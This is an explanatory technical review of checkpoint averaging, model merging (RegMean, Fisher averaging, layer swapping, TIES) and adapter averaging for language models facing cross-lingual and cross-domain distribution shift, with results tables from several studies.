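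Nearly all of FreeLB's gain in natural language inference comes from ContractNLI, where it raised accuracy from 37.1% to 40.9%. T0-3B and T5-3B, both used zero-shot, each scored 46.29% on that dataset, which suggests that they always predicted the same label. If so, FreeLB is still less accurate than always predicting that label, and its gain is weak evidence of better inference.

Only FreeLB's gain in entity recognition might lie above the line. It gained 0.2 points in distribution and an average of 0.9 under shift, while a logit slope of 1 would predict 0.3. But it lost 2.4 points on CoNLL and gained 2.8 and 2.3 on the other two shifted test sets, so the remaining 0.6 points could easily be noise. In sentiment classification, FreeLB improved in-distribution accuracy by half a point but did not change mean accuracy under shift.

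Gains of this size would also be hard to interpret for a soup. A convincing test on BOSS would need several soups, the individual runs averaged into them, and a separate trend for each shifted dataset.

### Other ways to get above the line

*SAFT* (2024), which updates only a sparse subset of a model's weights, consistently beat full fine-tuning under distribution shift on BOSS and beat LoRA on four of the five tasks. Full fine-tuning usually had the best or second-best in-distribution score, so better in-distribution performance is unlikely to explain most of SAFT's gains. But the main comparison uses SAFT's best OOD scores, so some of its advantage may come from choosing settings using the shifted data.

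Like interpolation towards the base, SAFT limits how much fine-tuning changes the model, but it does so without any averaging. Training fewer weights is evidently not enough by itself, since LoRA and other adapters did not raise effective robustness in Awadalla and colleagues' study.

Large models used without fine-tuning also did well under some of the BOSS shifts. GPT-3.5-turbo, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2023, scored 85.6% zero-shot on Amazon reviews, the in-distribution set, and averaged 73.3% on the three shifted sentiment sets. The plain fine-tuned model scored 90.9% and 57.5%, so GPT-3.5-turbo lies above the rising trend for sentiment. In question answering, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 12 points lower than the fine-tuned model on SQuAD but 3 points higher under shift. In entity recognition, it scored far lower both in-distribution and under shift.

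Yuan and colleagues picked test sets on which fine-tuned models had done badly, which favours the larger model in these comparisons. They also warn that large models may have seen the test data during pre-training. The only shift they consider certain for such models is a shift in time, tested with text published after the pre-training data was collected. Researchers who average newer models face the same problem, because a high score on an old "unseen" dataset may reflect memorisation.

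## Checkpoint averaging for transfer to other languages

The question answering and classification tests above changed the source of the text but kept it in English. Many languages have little labelled data for most tasks, so developers often rely on zero-shot cross-lingual transfer from English. In this setting, averaging the checkpoints of a single run improves transfer on several tasks without extra training.

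Most of the evidence comes from two studies by Schmidt, Vulić and Glavaš (2023), both of XLM-R, an encoder pre-trained on text in about 100 languages. *Free Lunch* averaged the checkpoints of XLM-R base. *One For All & All For One* then used XLM-R large and also averaged separate runs.

### Why English validation data misleads

Keung and colleagues (2020), cited by Schmidt and colleagues, found that a checkpoint's English validation score often correlates poorly with its performance in the target language. The score is therefore an unreliable way to choose a checkpoint, even though it is the obvious one when there are no labelled examples in the target language.

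Schmidt and colleagues tested how much choosing settings by English score can reduce transfer to other languages. They fine-tuned XLM-R large with 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size, using three seeds for each. The tasks were natural language inference, question answering (TyDiQA) and named entity recognition, in which a model labels the names of people, places and organisations. The table compares final checkpoints from the setting with the best English score and the setting that transferred best.

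| Task | Best English setting: English | Other languages | Best transfer setting: English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 90.2 | 77.3 (mean of two tied settings) | 90.1 | 77.6 |
| Question answering | 77.0 | 71.2 | 74.8 | 73.7 |
| Entity recognition | 86.0 | 41.0 | 81.9 | 45.9 |

English validation works well enough for natural language inference but lowers entity recognition scores by 4.9 points. The learning rate explains much of that loss. At a batch size of 16, raising the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 3×10⁻⁵ improved English entity recognition from 81.9 to 85.5 but lowered the score in other languages from 45.9 to 37.4. Larger updates probably fit the English data better but overwrite more of what the model learned about other languages in pre-training, which an English validation set cannot detect.

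Even for natural language inference, the English validation score is an imprecise guide to transfer. Of the 63 runs, the one that transferred best on XNLI, a standard set of translated inference examples, beat the others by about a point but ranked only third on English validation.

Some researchers choose checkpoints using validation data in the target languages. This gives higher scores, but the transfer is no longer zero-shot. Schmidt and colleagues note that the validation examples would help more as training data, and they use this selection method only as a reference point.

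### Averaging the checkpoints of one run

Schmidt and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R base on English data for 10 epochs, or 20 for the small question answering dataset. The learning rate rose briefly and then fell steadily. They saved one checkpoint per epoch and averaged all of them with equal weight, so the method needs no validation data in any language. The table gives the mean over all target languages, with the standard deviation over five seeds.

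| Task | Final checkpoint | Average of all checkpoints | Chosen on English | Chosen on target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 61.8 ± 0.3 | 62.8 ± 0.1 | 61.9 ± 0.3 | 62.3 ± 0.2 |
| Question answering | 54.2 ± 0.7 | 54.9 ± 0.2 | 54.8 ± 1.0 | 56.5 ± 0.5 |
| Entity recognition | 47.1 ± 0.9 | 49.3 ± 0.9 | 47.4 ± 1.1 | 51.0 ± 1.4 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 68.1 ± 0.5 | 68.0 ± 0.4 | 68.1 ± 0.6 | 68.8 ± 0.5 |

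Assuming the two sets of scores are independent, the gain over the final checkpoint is about seven standard errors for inference, four for entity recognition and two for question answering. The gains in inference and entity recognition are therefore unlikely to be due to chance. In question answering, the averaged checkpoint scores only 0.1 points higher than the checkpoint chosen using English data, although its scores vary much less between seeds.

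Averaging improves entity recognition partly by offsetting the effects of training too long. When Schmidt and colleagues trained for half as long, the final checkpoint scored 48.8 instead of 47.1, close to the averaged model's 49.3. For natural language inference, halving the training recovered only 0.3 of the 1.0 points gained by averaging. A developer without target-language data would not know to stop early, so averaging is still useful.

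Averaging also makes scores depend less on the learning rate. Across three learning rates, each with and without a schedule that lowers the rate during training, the final checkpoints scored between 57.3 and 61.9 on natural language inference, while the averages scored between 61.7 and 62.8. The largest gain, 4.4 points, came from the highest rate without a schedule. This fits the simplified calculation for GLUE, in which averaging helps most when the learning rate is still high at the end of training.

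In few-shot transfer, the model also trains on a few labelled examples in each target language. Schmidt and colleagues used between 5 and 250 per language, and averaging beat the final checkpoint in all 20 combinations of task and number of examples. The gains ranged from 0.2 to 1.5 points and were usually larger with fewer examples. In entity recognition, the gain was 1.5 points with 5 examples and 0.5 with 250. Averaging also beat the checkpoint chosen on target-language validation data in 16 of the 20 combinations. Scores varied between seeds and samples of examples about as much with averaging as without it, whereas in zero-shot transfer averaging made results steadier.

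### Gains in English and in other languages

The results for XLM-R large help show whether averaging adds effective robustness, that is, improvement beyond what better English scores would predict. The table gives the mean change over the 21 settings when the average of a run's checkpoints replaces its final checkpoint.

| Task | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | +0.6 | +1.3 |
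| Question answering | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Question answering, without the lowest learning rate | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| Entity recognition | −0.5 | +3.0 |

Averaging gave effective robustness in entity recognition, where it improved transfer while slightly lowering the English score. In natural language inference, the gain was twice as large in other languages as in English, but it mostly followed the trend among models without averaging. For example, with the highest learning rate and smallest batch, averaging raised accuracy from 86.7% to 87.7% in English and from 67.9% to 73.0% in other languages. A final checkpoint from another setting, without averaging, scored 87.8% in English and 73.3% in other languages. In question answering, averaging helped English more than the other languages.

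### Giving every run the same head

Averaging separate runs can add to the gain, but Schmidt and colleagues argue that it fails if each run starts with its own random classification head. The head has a vector of weights w for each label and scores the label as w·z, where z is the encoder's output for the text. The problem then arises in three steps:

1. Each run draws its own random w. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other.
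2. Training changes the encoder so that texts with a given label produce outputs closer to that run's w. Two runs therefore push the same text in unrelated directions.
3. Averaging mixes the heads and the encoders. Each head then responds to its own encoder's share of the change but hardly at all to the others'.

A simplified linear version shows the size of the effect. Suppose that run i adds a·wᵢ to the encoder's output for the correct label, and that the vectors wᵢ have length 1 and are at right angles. Each run alone adds a to the label's score. The average of k runs adds

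((1/k) Σ wᵢ) · ((a/k) Σ wᵢ) = a/k.

With five runs, averaging leaves only a fifth of the useful signal. The averaged head's random responses to the rest of the output shrink less, to about 1/√5, or 45%, so they are more likely to determine the label. If all the runs share one head w, the score is w·(a·w) = a, and averaging loses none of the signal.

To give the runs a shared head, Schmidt and colleagues first fine-tune the model once. They then start several new runs from the pre-trained encoder, copy the trained head into each, and keep it frozen while the encoder trains. This requires one extra run. Few-shot transfer does not need the procedure because every run already starts from the same English fine-tuned model. The researchers say that preliminary experiments confirmed the problem with random heads, but they give no scores.

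With the shared head, averaging the final checkpoints of five runs scored 63.0 on inference and 48.4 on entity recognition. Averaging the checkpoints of one run did about as well, at 62.8 and 49.3, with a fraction of the training. Averaging every checkpoint of all five runs did best, at 63.5 and 50.0.

Freezing the head is not always necessary. For entity recognition with XLM-R large, Schmidt and colleagues started every run from the same randomly initialized head and trained it, which improved scores by about a point. A frozen head also keeps any quirks of the run that produced it, which averaging could otherwise reduce.

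### Averaging runs instead of choosing between them

Schmidt and colleagues also compared two ways of using a hyperparameter search: keeping the run with the best English score and averaging all the runs. They randomly drew up to ten runs with different settings, one at a time, from the 63 trained models, and repeated this ten times. The table gives the results after all ten runs were drawn.

| Task | Taken from each run | Best run by English score | Average of ten runs |
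|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | checkpoint chosen on English | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| Inference | average of all checkpoints | 77.6 | 78.3 |
| Question answering | checkpoint chosen on English | 71.7 | 74.4 |
| Question answering | average of all checkpoints | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| Entity recognition | checkpoint chosen on English | 39.9 | 46.2 |
| Entity recognition | average of all checkpoints | 44.4 | 48.4 |

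In entity recognition, the full method scores 48.4, compared with 39.9 for ordinary selection. This 8.5-point gain comes from averaging both within and across runs. Averaging within runs adds 4.5 points by itself, and averaging across runs adds 6.3. Scores on inference also improve, but by less than a point.

Most of the improvement comes from the first few runs averaged. Averaging two or three runs was enough to match or beat the best single run chosen from any number. In entity recognition, selecting a run by its performance on English did not benefit from having more runs to choose from. It scored 41.1 with one run and 39.9 with ten, although these scores vary by two or three points between draws.

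The average also came close to the scores from selecting models on target-language validation data, which were 78.4 on inference, 73.9 on question answering and 49.9 on entity recognition. Selecting this way allows a different model for each language, which helps most in entity recognition, where the languages differ greatly.

### Why selecting the ingredients hurts

Schmidt and colleagues also built a soup from the five checkpoints with the best English scores across all available runs. With ten runs, this soup scored 42.8 on entity recognition, 5.6 points below the average of all checkpoints. Using the best ten checkpoints instead of five did not help.

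They attribute this to a lack of diversity, because the best checkpoints often come from the same run. In the error formula from the image studies, averaging M models reduces the error by ((M−1)/M)·(var − cov), so averaging similar checkpoints helps little. Suppose each checkpoint has a variance of 2. Averaging five checkpoints from one run, with a covariance of 1.8, reduces the error by 0.16. Averaging five from separate runs, with a covariance of 0.6, reduces it by 1.12, seven times as much.

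A second cause is probably that the soup's models transfer poorly. In entity recognition, the settings with the best English scores transfer worse than those with low learning rates, so a soup chosen by English score leaves out some of the models that would help most. The experiment does not separate the two causes. Greedy selection had a similar but milder effect on the image soups.

### Small datasets and part-of-speech tagging

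Averaging checkpoints equally can hurt when some of them have not yet learned the task. TyDiQA has only 3,696 English training questions, and with XLM-R large at the lowest learning rate and largest batch size, the final checkpoint scored 70.9 but the average only 49.8. Checkpoints were saved every tenth of a run, which was about 230 updates at a very low learning rate in this case, compared with over 6,000 updates for natural language inference. At higher learning rates, the question answering model learned fast enough for averaging to help, and the best setting's score rose from 71.7 to 75.1.

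Schmidt and colleagues suggest using English validation data to remove checkpoints that have barely learned the task. This would be safer than using the data to pick the single best checkpoint, but they did not test this approach.

In part-of-speech tagging (labeling each word as a noun, verb and so on), averaging lowered the zero-shot score by 0.1 points. Averaging across runs did not help either. The researchers first suggested that transfer from English had reached its limit on this task, but in the later study they called the cause unclear. One possibility is that the errors are mostly bias shared by every checkpoint. XLM-R base had an F1 score of only about 29 on Chinese and 22 on Japanese, and averaging improved each by only about a point.

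A similar limit appears in natural language inference, where averaging raised accuracy by 1.3 points on XNLI and 1.6 on a set of Indian languages, but only 0.5 on ten indigenous languages of the Americas. Accuracy on those ten languages was about 40%, where guessing would score 33%. Averaging evidently cannot give a model knowledge of a language it never learned.

### When the language and the text source both change

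The entity recognition models were trained on English WikiANN, which consists of Wikipedia text. They were tested on WikiANN in other languages and on MasakhaNER, a collection of news in African languages. MasakhaNER therefore differs from the training data in both language and text source.

Schmidt and colleagues report that, with XLM-R large, checkpoint averaging did about as well as ordinary selection on WikiANN but produced very large gains on MasakhaNER. They do not give separate scores for the two datasets, but for a single run, averaging raised the mean over all test languages from 40.8 to 44.6. If none of that gain came from WikiANN and every language counted equally, the gain on MasakhaNER's African news data would have been about 9 points.

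The results for XLM-R base do not show this contrast. Averaging raised the WikiANN score from 57.4 to 59.6 and the MasakhaNER score from 22.3 to 24.3, so the gains were nearly equal in points, though larger on MasakhaNER in relative terms. Two languages that appear in both datasets give a more direct comparison:

| Language | WikiANN, final → average | MasakhaNER, final → average |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 41.7 → 44.8 | 30.7 → 32.9 |
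| Yoruba | 29.8 → 45.4 | 11.5 → 11.5 |

In both languages, averaging improved scores more on Wikipedia text than on news. The Yoruba scores vary by several points between seeds, but the results don't support the idea that averaging helps most when both the language and the type of text change. The large gains on MasakhaNER may be specific to the larger model or to the wider range of hyperparameters in that study.

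### Merging larger models across languages

Research on larger text generators has mostly merged models with different skills instead of averaging checkpoints. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on English maths problems and another on general instructions in the target language. They wanted a model that could solve maths problems in that language without being trained on any.

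Their method, layer swapping, starts from the maths model and replaces its first and last few layers with those of the language model. The researchers had found that language training mainly changed the outer layers, and that undoing the maths training in the first five and last two of the 32 layers did not lower maths performance. The method can also average the two models' layers at the boundaries, but this made no significant difference.

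The table gives mean accuracy on MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages. The best configurations are those that scored highest on MGSM itself.

| Language | Base | Maths model | Plain average, best configuration | Layer swap, default | Layer swap, best configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 23.0 |
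| Bengali | 29.2 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.7 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 40.1 |
| Mean | 24.9 | 32.7 | 31.4 | 32.7 | 33.7 |

Bandarkar and colleagues report that layer swapping outperforms the individual models and plain averaging by 10%. These means do not support that figure for the comparison with the maths model. The default version of layer swapping only matches the maths model overall, gaining about three points in Swahili and Telugu and losing four in Japanese. The researchers also chose the maths models partly by their scores across languages, so the comparison is not strictly zero-shot.

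Layer swapping also improved scores in a wider test, but the gains were small. Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, tried it on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. The base models averaged 19.0%, training on both datasets together gave 20.4%, and layer swapping gave 21.5%. The differences were statistically significant. However, they usually report the best of three ways to divide the layers, which may account for some of the 1.1-point advantage over joint training.

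In the closest test of run averaging in this work, Bandarkar and colleagues averaged three maths models and three language models before swapping layers, and the result was about as good as using one of each. The gains that Schmidt and colleagues found with XLM-R may therefore not carry over to larger generative models, though Bandarkar and colleagues used short runs and had already selected the best checkpoints.

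Other work has used merging to add a language to a model that already follows instructions. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) combined instruction-tuned models with base models adapted to Basque, Galician, Catalan or Spanish. This substantially improved benchmark and translation scores, most clearly for Basque, but instruction following got worse in some cases. Linear merging and task arithmetic were the best methods overall. *Transport and Merge* (2026) transferred weights between models with different architectures and raised scores on the language category of a Malay knowledge test from 38.4 to 40.5, or to 41.7 with further training.

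Translation is one case where merging models across languages fails. Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B separately for each direction between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, using 5 to 10 million sentence pairs each. They merged the four models that translate from English, and separately the four that translate into English, using task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and a fourth method. The scores are mean BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

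| Direction | Base | Separate model for each language | One model trained on all four | Merged models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | 10.8 | 32.6 | 17.9 | 21.4 to 22.1 |
| Out of English | 2.3 | 18.2 | 11.2 | 0.3 to 3.6 |

Merging translation models worked fairly well when they all translated into English, and even beat joint training, but merging models with different target languages destroyed nearly all of what they had learned. Gain and colleagues found that the separate models use largely the same neurons, but that their upper layers, which produce the output language, change in incompatible ways. Restoring the upper layers of the model for the target language improved the translations. An XLM-R classifier avoids this conflict because its labels are the same in every language.

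## Combining classifiers trained on different text sources

Developers sometimes have several labelled datasets for one task, each from a different kind of text, and want a model that works on yet another kind. DomainBed poses the same problem for images, but its runs normally train on all the source domains together. In *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models*, Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022) instead fine-tuned one model per text source and merged the models, because an organisation may be willing to release a model but not its private training data.

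Plain averaging gives all models equal influence over each weight, even a model that barely used that weight on its training texts. Jin and colleagues compared it with two rules that give the models unequal influence.

### RegMean

Jin and colleagues' own rule, RegMean (regression mean), merges each linear layer so that its outputs stay close to those of the original layers. Let Xᵢ hold the inputs that reach the layer when model i reads its own training texts, with one row per input, and let Wᵢ be that model's weights. RegMean chooses the W that minimises

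Σ ‖XᵢW − XᵢWᵢ‖².

This is a least-squares regression with the original layers' outputs as targets. Setting the derivative to zero gives

W = (Σ XᵢᵀXᵢ)⁻¹ Σ XᵢᵀXᵢWᵢ.

A layer with a single weight shows how RegMean differs from plain averaging. Model A has weight 2 and receives the inputs 1 and 3, whose squares sum to 10. Model B has weight 5 and receives 1 and 1, whose squares sum to 2. RegMean gives (10×2 + 2×5)/12 = 2.5, while the plain average is 3.5. The total squared error over the four inputs is 15 at 2.5 and 27 at 3.5. RegMean keeps the merged weight closer to A's because A's inputs are larger, so changing A's weight would alter its outputs more.

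The benefit can be greater with more inputs. Suppose one input is active only in A's texts and another only in B's. RegMean uses A's weight for the first and B's weight for the second, which preserves both models' outputs exactly. If every model receives the same inputs, RegMean reduces to the plain average.

The full formula produced very poor merges of T5 models and of DeBERTa encoders. Jin and colleagues therefore shrink the entries of XᵢᵀXᵢ that link different inputs, multiplying them by 0.1 for T5 and 0.9 for the other models. This keeps the merged weights closer to the originals. Jin and colleagues use plain averages for the remaining weights, such as embeddings and biases.

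RegMean also treats each layer in isolation. It computes a layer's inputs with the original model, but in the merged model those inputs come from earlier layers that merging has changed. *RegMean++* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2025) found that the merged model's internal representations drift further from the originals with depth. Its method computes each layer's inputs using the layers already merged. On eight image tasks, this raised the mean accuracy of a merged CLIP model from 82.4% to 84.4%. A plain average reached 66.3%, and joint training reached 88.6%.

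### Fisher-weighted averaging

Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, start from probability instead of regression. They treat each model's weights as the centre of a Gaussian distribution over plausible weights, and look for the single set of weights that is most probable under all the distributions together. If every Gaussian has the same width in every direction, the answer is the plain average. Otherwise, for each weight j,

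θ⁽ʲ⁾ = Σ Fᵢ⁽ʲ⁾θᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ / Σ Fᵢ⁽ʲ⁾,

where Fᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the Fisher information, the mean squared gradient of the log-probability of a label drawn from the model's own predictions. It is large when a small change to the weight would noticeably change the predictions.

In the one-weight example, with Gaussian errors of equal size, the Fisher information is proportional to the mean squared input, which is 5 for A and 1 for B, so the merged weight is again (5×2 + 1×5)/6 = 2.5. In larger networks the rules differ because Fisher averaging measures each weight's effect on the final prediction separately, while RegMean uses only one layer's output but accounts for inputs that tend to occur together.

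Both rules need statistics computed from texts as well as the models' weights. RegMean uses the matrices XᵢᵀXᵢ, which take one forward pass over some training texts to compute and about as much storage as the model. Fisher averaging needs a gradient for each example, so it takes about as much computation as training on those examples. Neither needs labels, and the people who trained a model can release these statistics without the texts, although Jin and colleagues warn that the matrices might leak information about the texts. Few texts are enough for RegMean, whose scores on emotion classification levelled off at about 100 batches of 16.

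Matena and Raffel tested their rule on five public BERT models for each of three GLUE tasks. It beat the plain average on all three and roughly matched an ensemble, but they tested it only on in-distribution data.

### Scores on unseen sources

Jin and colleagues tested the rules under distribution shift on two tasks. For emotion classification, they trained models on five datasets: everyday dialogues (DailyDialog), two sets of tweets (CrowdFlower and TEC), fairy tales, and people's descriptions of emotional experiences (ISEAR). The five unseen datasets were four sets of tweets and one set of news headlines. For named entity recognition, they trained models on six parts of the OntoNotes collection: newswire, broadcast news, broadcast conversation, magazines, telephone conversations, and web text. The unseen datasets were CoNLL, which is newswire, and a set of tweets.

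The table gives F1 × 100 on the unseen sets. The RoBERTa and DeBERTa emotion models all started from the same classification head, while T5 generated "yes" or "no" as text.

| Method | Emotion, RoBERTa-base | Emotion, T5-base | Emotion, DeBERTa-large | CoNLL, RoBERTa-base | CoNLL, DeBERTa-large | Twitter, RoBERTa-base | Twitter, DeBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single models, mean | 21.7 | 30.3 | 20.8 | 67.9 | 69.8 | 44.5 | 41.1 |
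| Best single model | 30.1 | 37.5 | 31.1 | 80.2 | 83.3 | 58.4 | 52.5 |
| Plain average | 11.2 | 38.8 | 0.8 | 73.9 | 55.0 | 48.1 | 29.9 |
| Fisher average | 20.7 | 37.8 | 5.8 | 68.7 | 42.1 | 45.8 | 26.1 |
| RegMean | 22.8 | 39.6 | 16.4 | 78.3 | 80.4 | 50.7 | 46.8 |
| Ensemble | 11.9 | 28.1 | 12.6 | 85.5 | 80.6 | 48.4 | 48.6 |
| Joint training | 28.3 | 37.7 | 30.9 | 78.5 | 80.6 | 33.2 | 43.6 |

RegMean beats the other two merging rules in all seven columns. Fisher averaging beats the plain average in only two, so its advantage on GLUE did not carry over.

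Merging clearly beats the best single-source model only with T5, where RegMean gains about two points and plain averaging gains just over one. Jin and colleagues set T5's scaling factor to 0.1, which also gave the highest scores on the unseen sets, so some of RegMean's gain may come from tuning. Plain averaging has no scaling factor to tune, so its smaller gain is more trustworthy. In five of the other six columns, RegMean beats the average score of the single-source models but not the best one. With DeBERTa on emotions, it falls below even that average.

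The best single model is a demanding baseline, because a developer may not know which source will transfer best. Jin and colleagues say they picked it on validation data. For RoBERTa on emotions, it is the ISEAR model, which also scores highest of the five on the unseen sets. But the gap between the best model and the mean reaches 14 points on Twitter, so even a rough guess at the right source could help more than merging all five models.

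The ensemble does worse than the mean single model on emotion classification with all three architectures. Overconfidence is a likely cause, as it was when an overconfident CLIP model degraded an average. Most lines in DailyDialog express no emotion, and the RoBERTa model trained on it scored only 8.2 on the unseen sets. If that model predicts with very high confidence that an emotion is absent, its logits can outweigh those of the other four models. The RoBERTa ensemble appears to do much better on CoNLL, scoring 85.5, but this figure matches its in-distribution score to two decimal places and may be a copying error.

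Merges were usually worse when the models started with different heads. RegMean's score with RoBERTa fell from 22.8 to 15.5, and the plain averages for both encoders scored 0 because they never identified an emotion correctly. The exception was the Fisher average of DeBERTa models, which rose from 5.8 to 32.0, slightly above the best single model's 31.1. Jin and colleagues suspect that a Fisher average can end up nearly identical to one of the models it combines, which would explain why these two scores are so close.

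### Which sources to merge

Jin and colleagues also used RegMean to merge every pair of RoBERTa emotion models. Seven of the ten merged models scored above the mean of their two members on the unseen sets, and the three exceptions all included the DailyDialog model. Only two merged models beat their better member. One of them, which combined the TEC and ISEAR models, scored 31.2, higher than any single model or the merge of all five.

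Including a poor source therefore hurts more than adding another source helps. In cross-lingual transfer, by contrast, Schmidt and colleagues did better by averaging all their checkpoints than by selecting on English scores, but those checkpoints all came from the same English data. Jin and colleagues selected models by their scores on the unseen sources, which requires labelled examples from those sources.

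### Merging compared with joint training

Joint training on the pooled datasets is the equivalent here of DomainBed's baseline. The next table shows RegMean's score minus joint training's, on both the training sources and the unseen ones.

| Task and model | On the training sources | On unseen sources |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, RoBERTa-base | −9.0 | −5.5 |
| Emotion, T5-base | −8.7 | +1.9 |
| Emotion, DeBERTa-large | −13.2 | −14.5 |
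| Entities, RoBERTa-base | −4.7 | −0.3 (CoNLL), +17.5 (Twitter) |
| Entities, DeBERTa-large | −4.6 | −0.2 (CoNLL), +3.2 (Twitter) |

On text from the training sources, merging always performs worse than joint training, but the gap mostly shrinks or disappears on unseen text, which is a sign of effective robustness.

The size of the advantage is much less certain. The 17.5-point gain on Twitter reflects the weakness of joint training more than the strength of RegMean, because the joint model scored 11 points below the mean of the single models. Jin and colleagues don't report variation across seeds, so the low joint score could come from one bad run. Joint training also scored below the best single source in six of the seven columns, which suggests a weak baseline. DailyDialog supplies 55% of the emotion training examples and ISEAR only 4%, so without rebalancing, the joint model learns mostly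 from the source that transfers worst.

Joint training did better in older work on Amazon reviews, where the sources are product categories of similar size. *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation with Mixture of Experts* (2018) reports that a single model trained on all the sources usually beats a model trained on the best single source, even when that source is chosen with hindsight.

In *Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Wright and Augenstein (2020) used the same kind of reviews to compare ensembles with joint training. They held out one of four product categories at a time, fine-tuned a DistilBERT model on each remaining category and another on all of them, and averaged the models' predictions. They did the same for rumour detection, using tweets about five news events. The scores are means over five seeds.

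| Method | Review sentiment, accuracy (%) | Rumours, F1 × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One jointly trained model | 89.5 | 62.3 |
| Ensemble, members trained separately | 90.0 | 62.2 |
| Ensemble, members trained together | 89.9 | 64.1 |

Averaging the predictions of separately trained models added half a point on reviews and nothing on rumours. Training the models together, partly to make their average prediction accurate, improved the ensemble's rumour score on four of the five events. Wright and Augenstein found that the models made nearly the same predictions, which leaves averaging little variance to remove.

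The successful DomainBed methods average several jointly trained models, but neither study tested this. A developer who has all the data could do the same, and a merge of single-source models that beats one joint model may not beat an average of several. A developer who has only the models cannot train jointly, so RegMean's scores are the relevant ones.

### Larger models

The closest replication with generative models is *Selecting and Merging* (Ding, Wei and Fan, 2025). They trained entity recognition adapters on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, one for each of six domains (news, social media, biomedicine, science and engineering, law, and traffic). They merged adapters with TIES and tested on seven other domains, including politics, music and restaurants. The table gives mean F1 × 100 across those seven domains.

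| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 60.9 | 57.1 |
| Best single adapter for each test domain | 61.9 | 60.7 |
| Vote among the adapters' outputs | 62.1 | 61.0 |
| Merge of all six | 64.3 | 60.2 |
| Merge of the three with the most similar training text | 64.4 | 61.4 |
| Two merges of three, with their outputs combined | 66.2 | 63.1 |

Merging all six adapters beat joint training by about three points with both models. Compared with the best adapter for each domain, merging did better with Llama and came within half a point with Qwen, which is a better result than most of Jin and colleagues' encoders achieved. Merging beat the vote with Llama but not with Qwen.

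As before, merging was costly on the sources themselves. On traffic text, the merged Qwen model scored 45.3 and the joint model 98.9.

Ding and colleagues' best method chooses two sets of three adapters without using labels from the new domain. The first set contains the adapters whose training text is most similar to the new text, and the second contains those that agree most with the adapters' majority vote on ten sampled examples. The method merges each set and runs both merges, which doubles the computation per input. The researchers chose to merge three adapters because that number gave the best average performance on the test domains, which slightly favours their method.

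The joint baseline may again be weak because the source datasets define entity types differently, so pooling them gives a model conflicting labels. B2NER, which other researchers trained jointly after reducing such conflicts, scored 64.6 on the same tests, about as high as the merge of all six Llama adapters.

The merging rule still matters at this size. Ding and colleagues report that plainly averaged models nearly lost the ability to produce correctly structured output. But in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) found no significant difference between rules when merging two Qwen3-8B agents trained on easier and harder tasks from one benchmark. The merged agents matched joint training, though this was not tested under distribution shift.

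Two other studies also favour merging models over training on pooled data. *Climate-ModernBERT* (2026) continued an encoder's pre-training separately on each of three text sources. Averaging the resulting models gave a mean F1 of 76.3 on climate-related tasks, 1.7 points above joint pre-training and 1.8 above the best single source. In speech recognition, *Exploring the potential and limitations of Model Merging for Multi-Domain Adaptation* (2026) compared eleven merging methods on Whisper models fine-tuned on ten European Portuguese datasets. Joint training was the most accurate on European Portuguese but could substantially reduce accuracy on other varieties of Portuguese and other languages, where most merges preserved or improved it.

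Ding and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the DomainBed design. They redivided their training data into five sets, each containing text from all six domains, and trained an adapter on each set. The adapters scored between 57.0 and 60.2 on the unseen domains, while the full selection-and-merging method scored 64.1. The method can therefore work even when the merged models do not specialise in different domains.

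## Averaging adapters for unseen text domains

Storing a fully fine-tuned model for every text source takes a lot of space, so many researchers, including Ding and colleagues, train adapters instead. Each adapter adds only a small set of weights to a frozen base model. For text from a new source, a developer can then average several existing adapters without any further training. The result depends on which adapters the developer averages and how.

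### Bottleneck adapters and low-rank updates

A bottleneck adapter is a small network placed after a layer of the frozen model. If the layer outputs x, the adapter returns

x + U·σ(D·x),

where the matrix D compresses x to a few numbers, σ is a nonlinear function and U expands the result to the original size. In the small version of GPT-2, whose layers output 768 numbers, an adapter with a bottleneck of 64 has about 98,000 weights per layer.

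A low-rank update, or LoRA, changes one of the model's weight matrices from W to W + BA. If W is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. For a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix and a rank of 8, B and A together have about 82,000 weights, while W has 26 million. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so the model initially behaves exactly like the base. After training, the developer can add BA to W so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

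### Averaging factors or products

Suppose B and A are single numbers, and one training run ends with (B, A) = (1, 1) and another with (−1, −1). Both products are 1, so the runs have made the same change to the model, and the mean of the products is also 1. Averaging the factors separately gives B = 0 and A = 0, whose product is 0, so the change is lost. Averaging two networks with swapped hidden units caused a similar loss.

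For any two low-rank updates, the mean of the products minus the product of the averaged factors is

¼(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂).

The difference disappears if the updates share either factor. Averaging the factors therefore loses little when runs start from the same random A and change it only slightly, but it can lose a lot when they start from different ones.

Averaging the products avoids this error. The mean of several products has a higher rank than each product, but it is still a single matrix that the developer can add to W. *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2025) reports that merging several LoRAs this way on Llama 2 and Llama 3 beat the best of eight individual LoRAs on commonsense questions.

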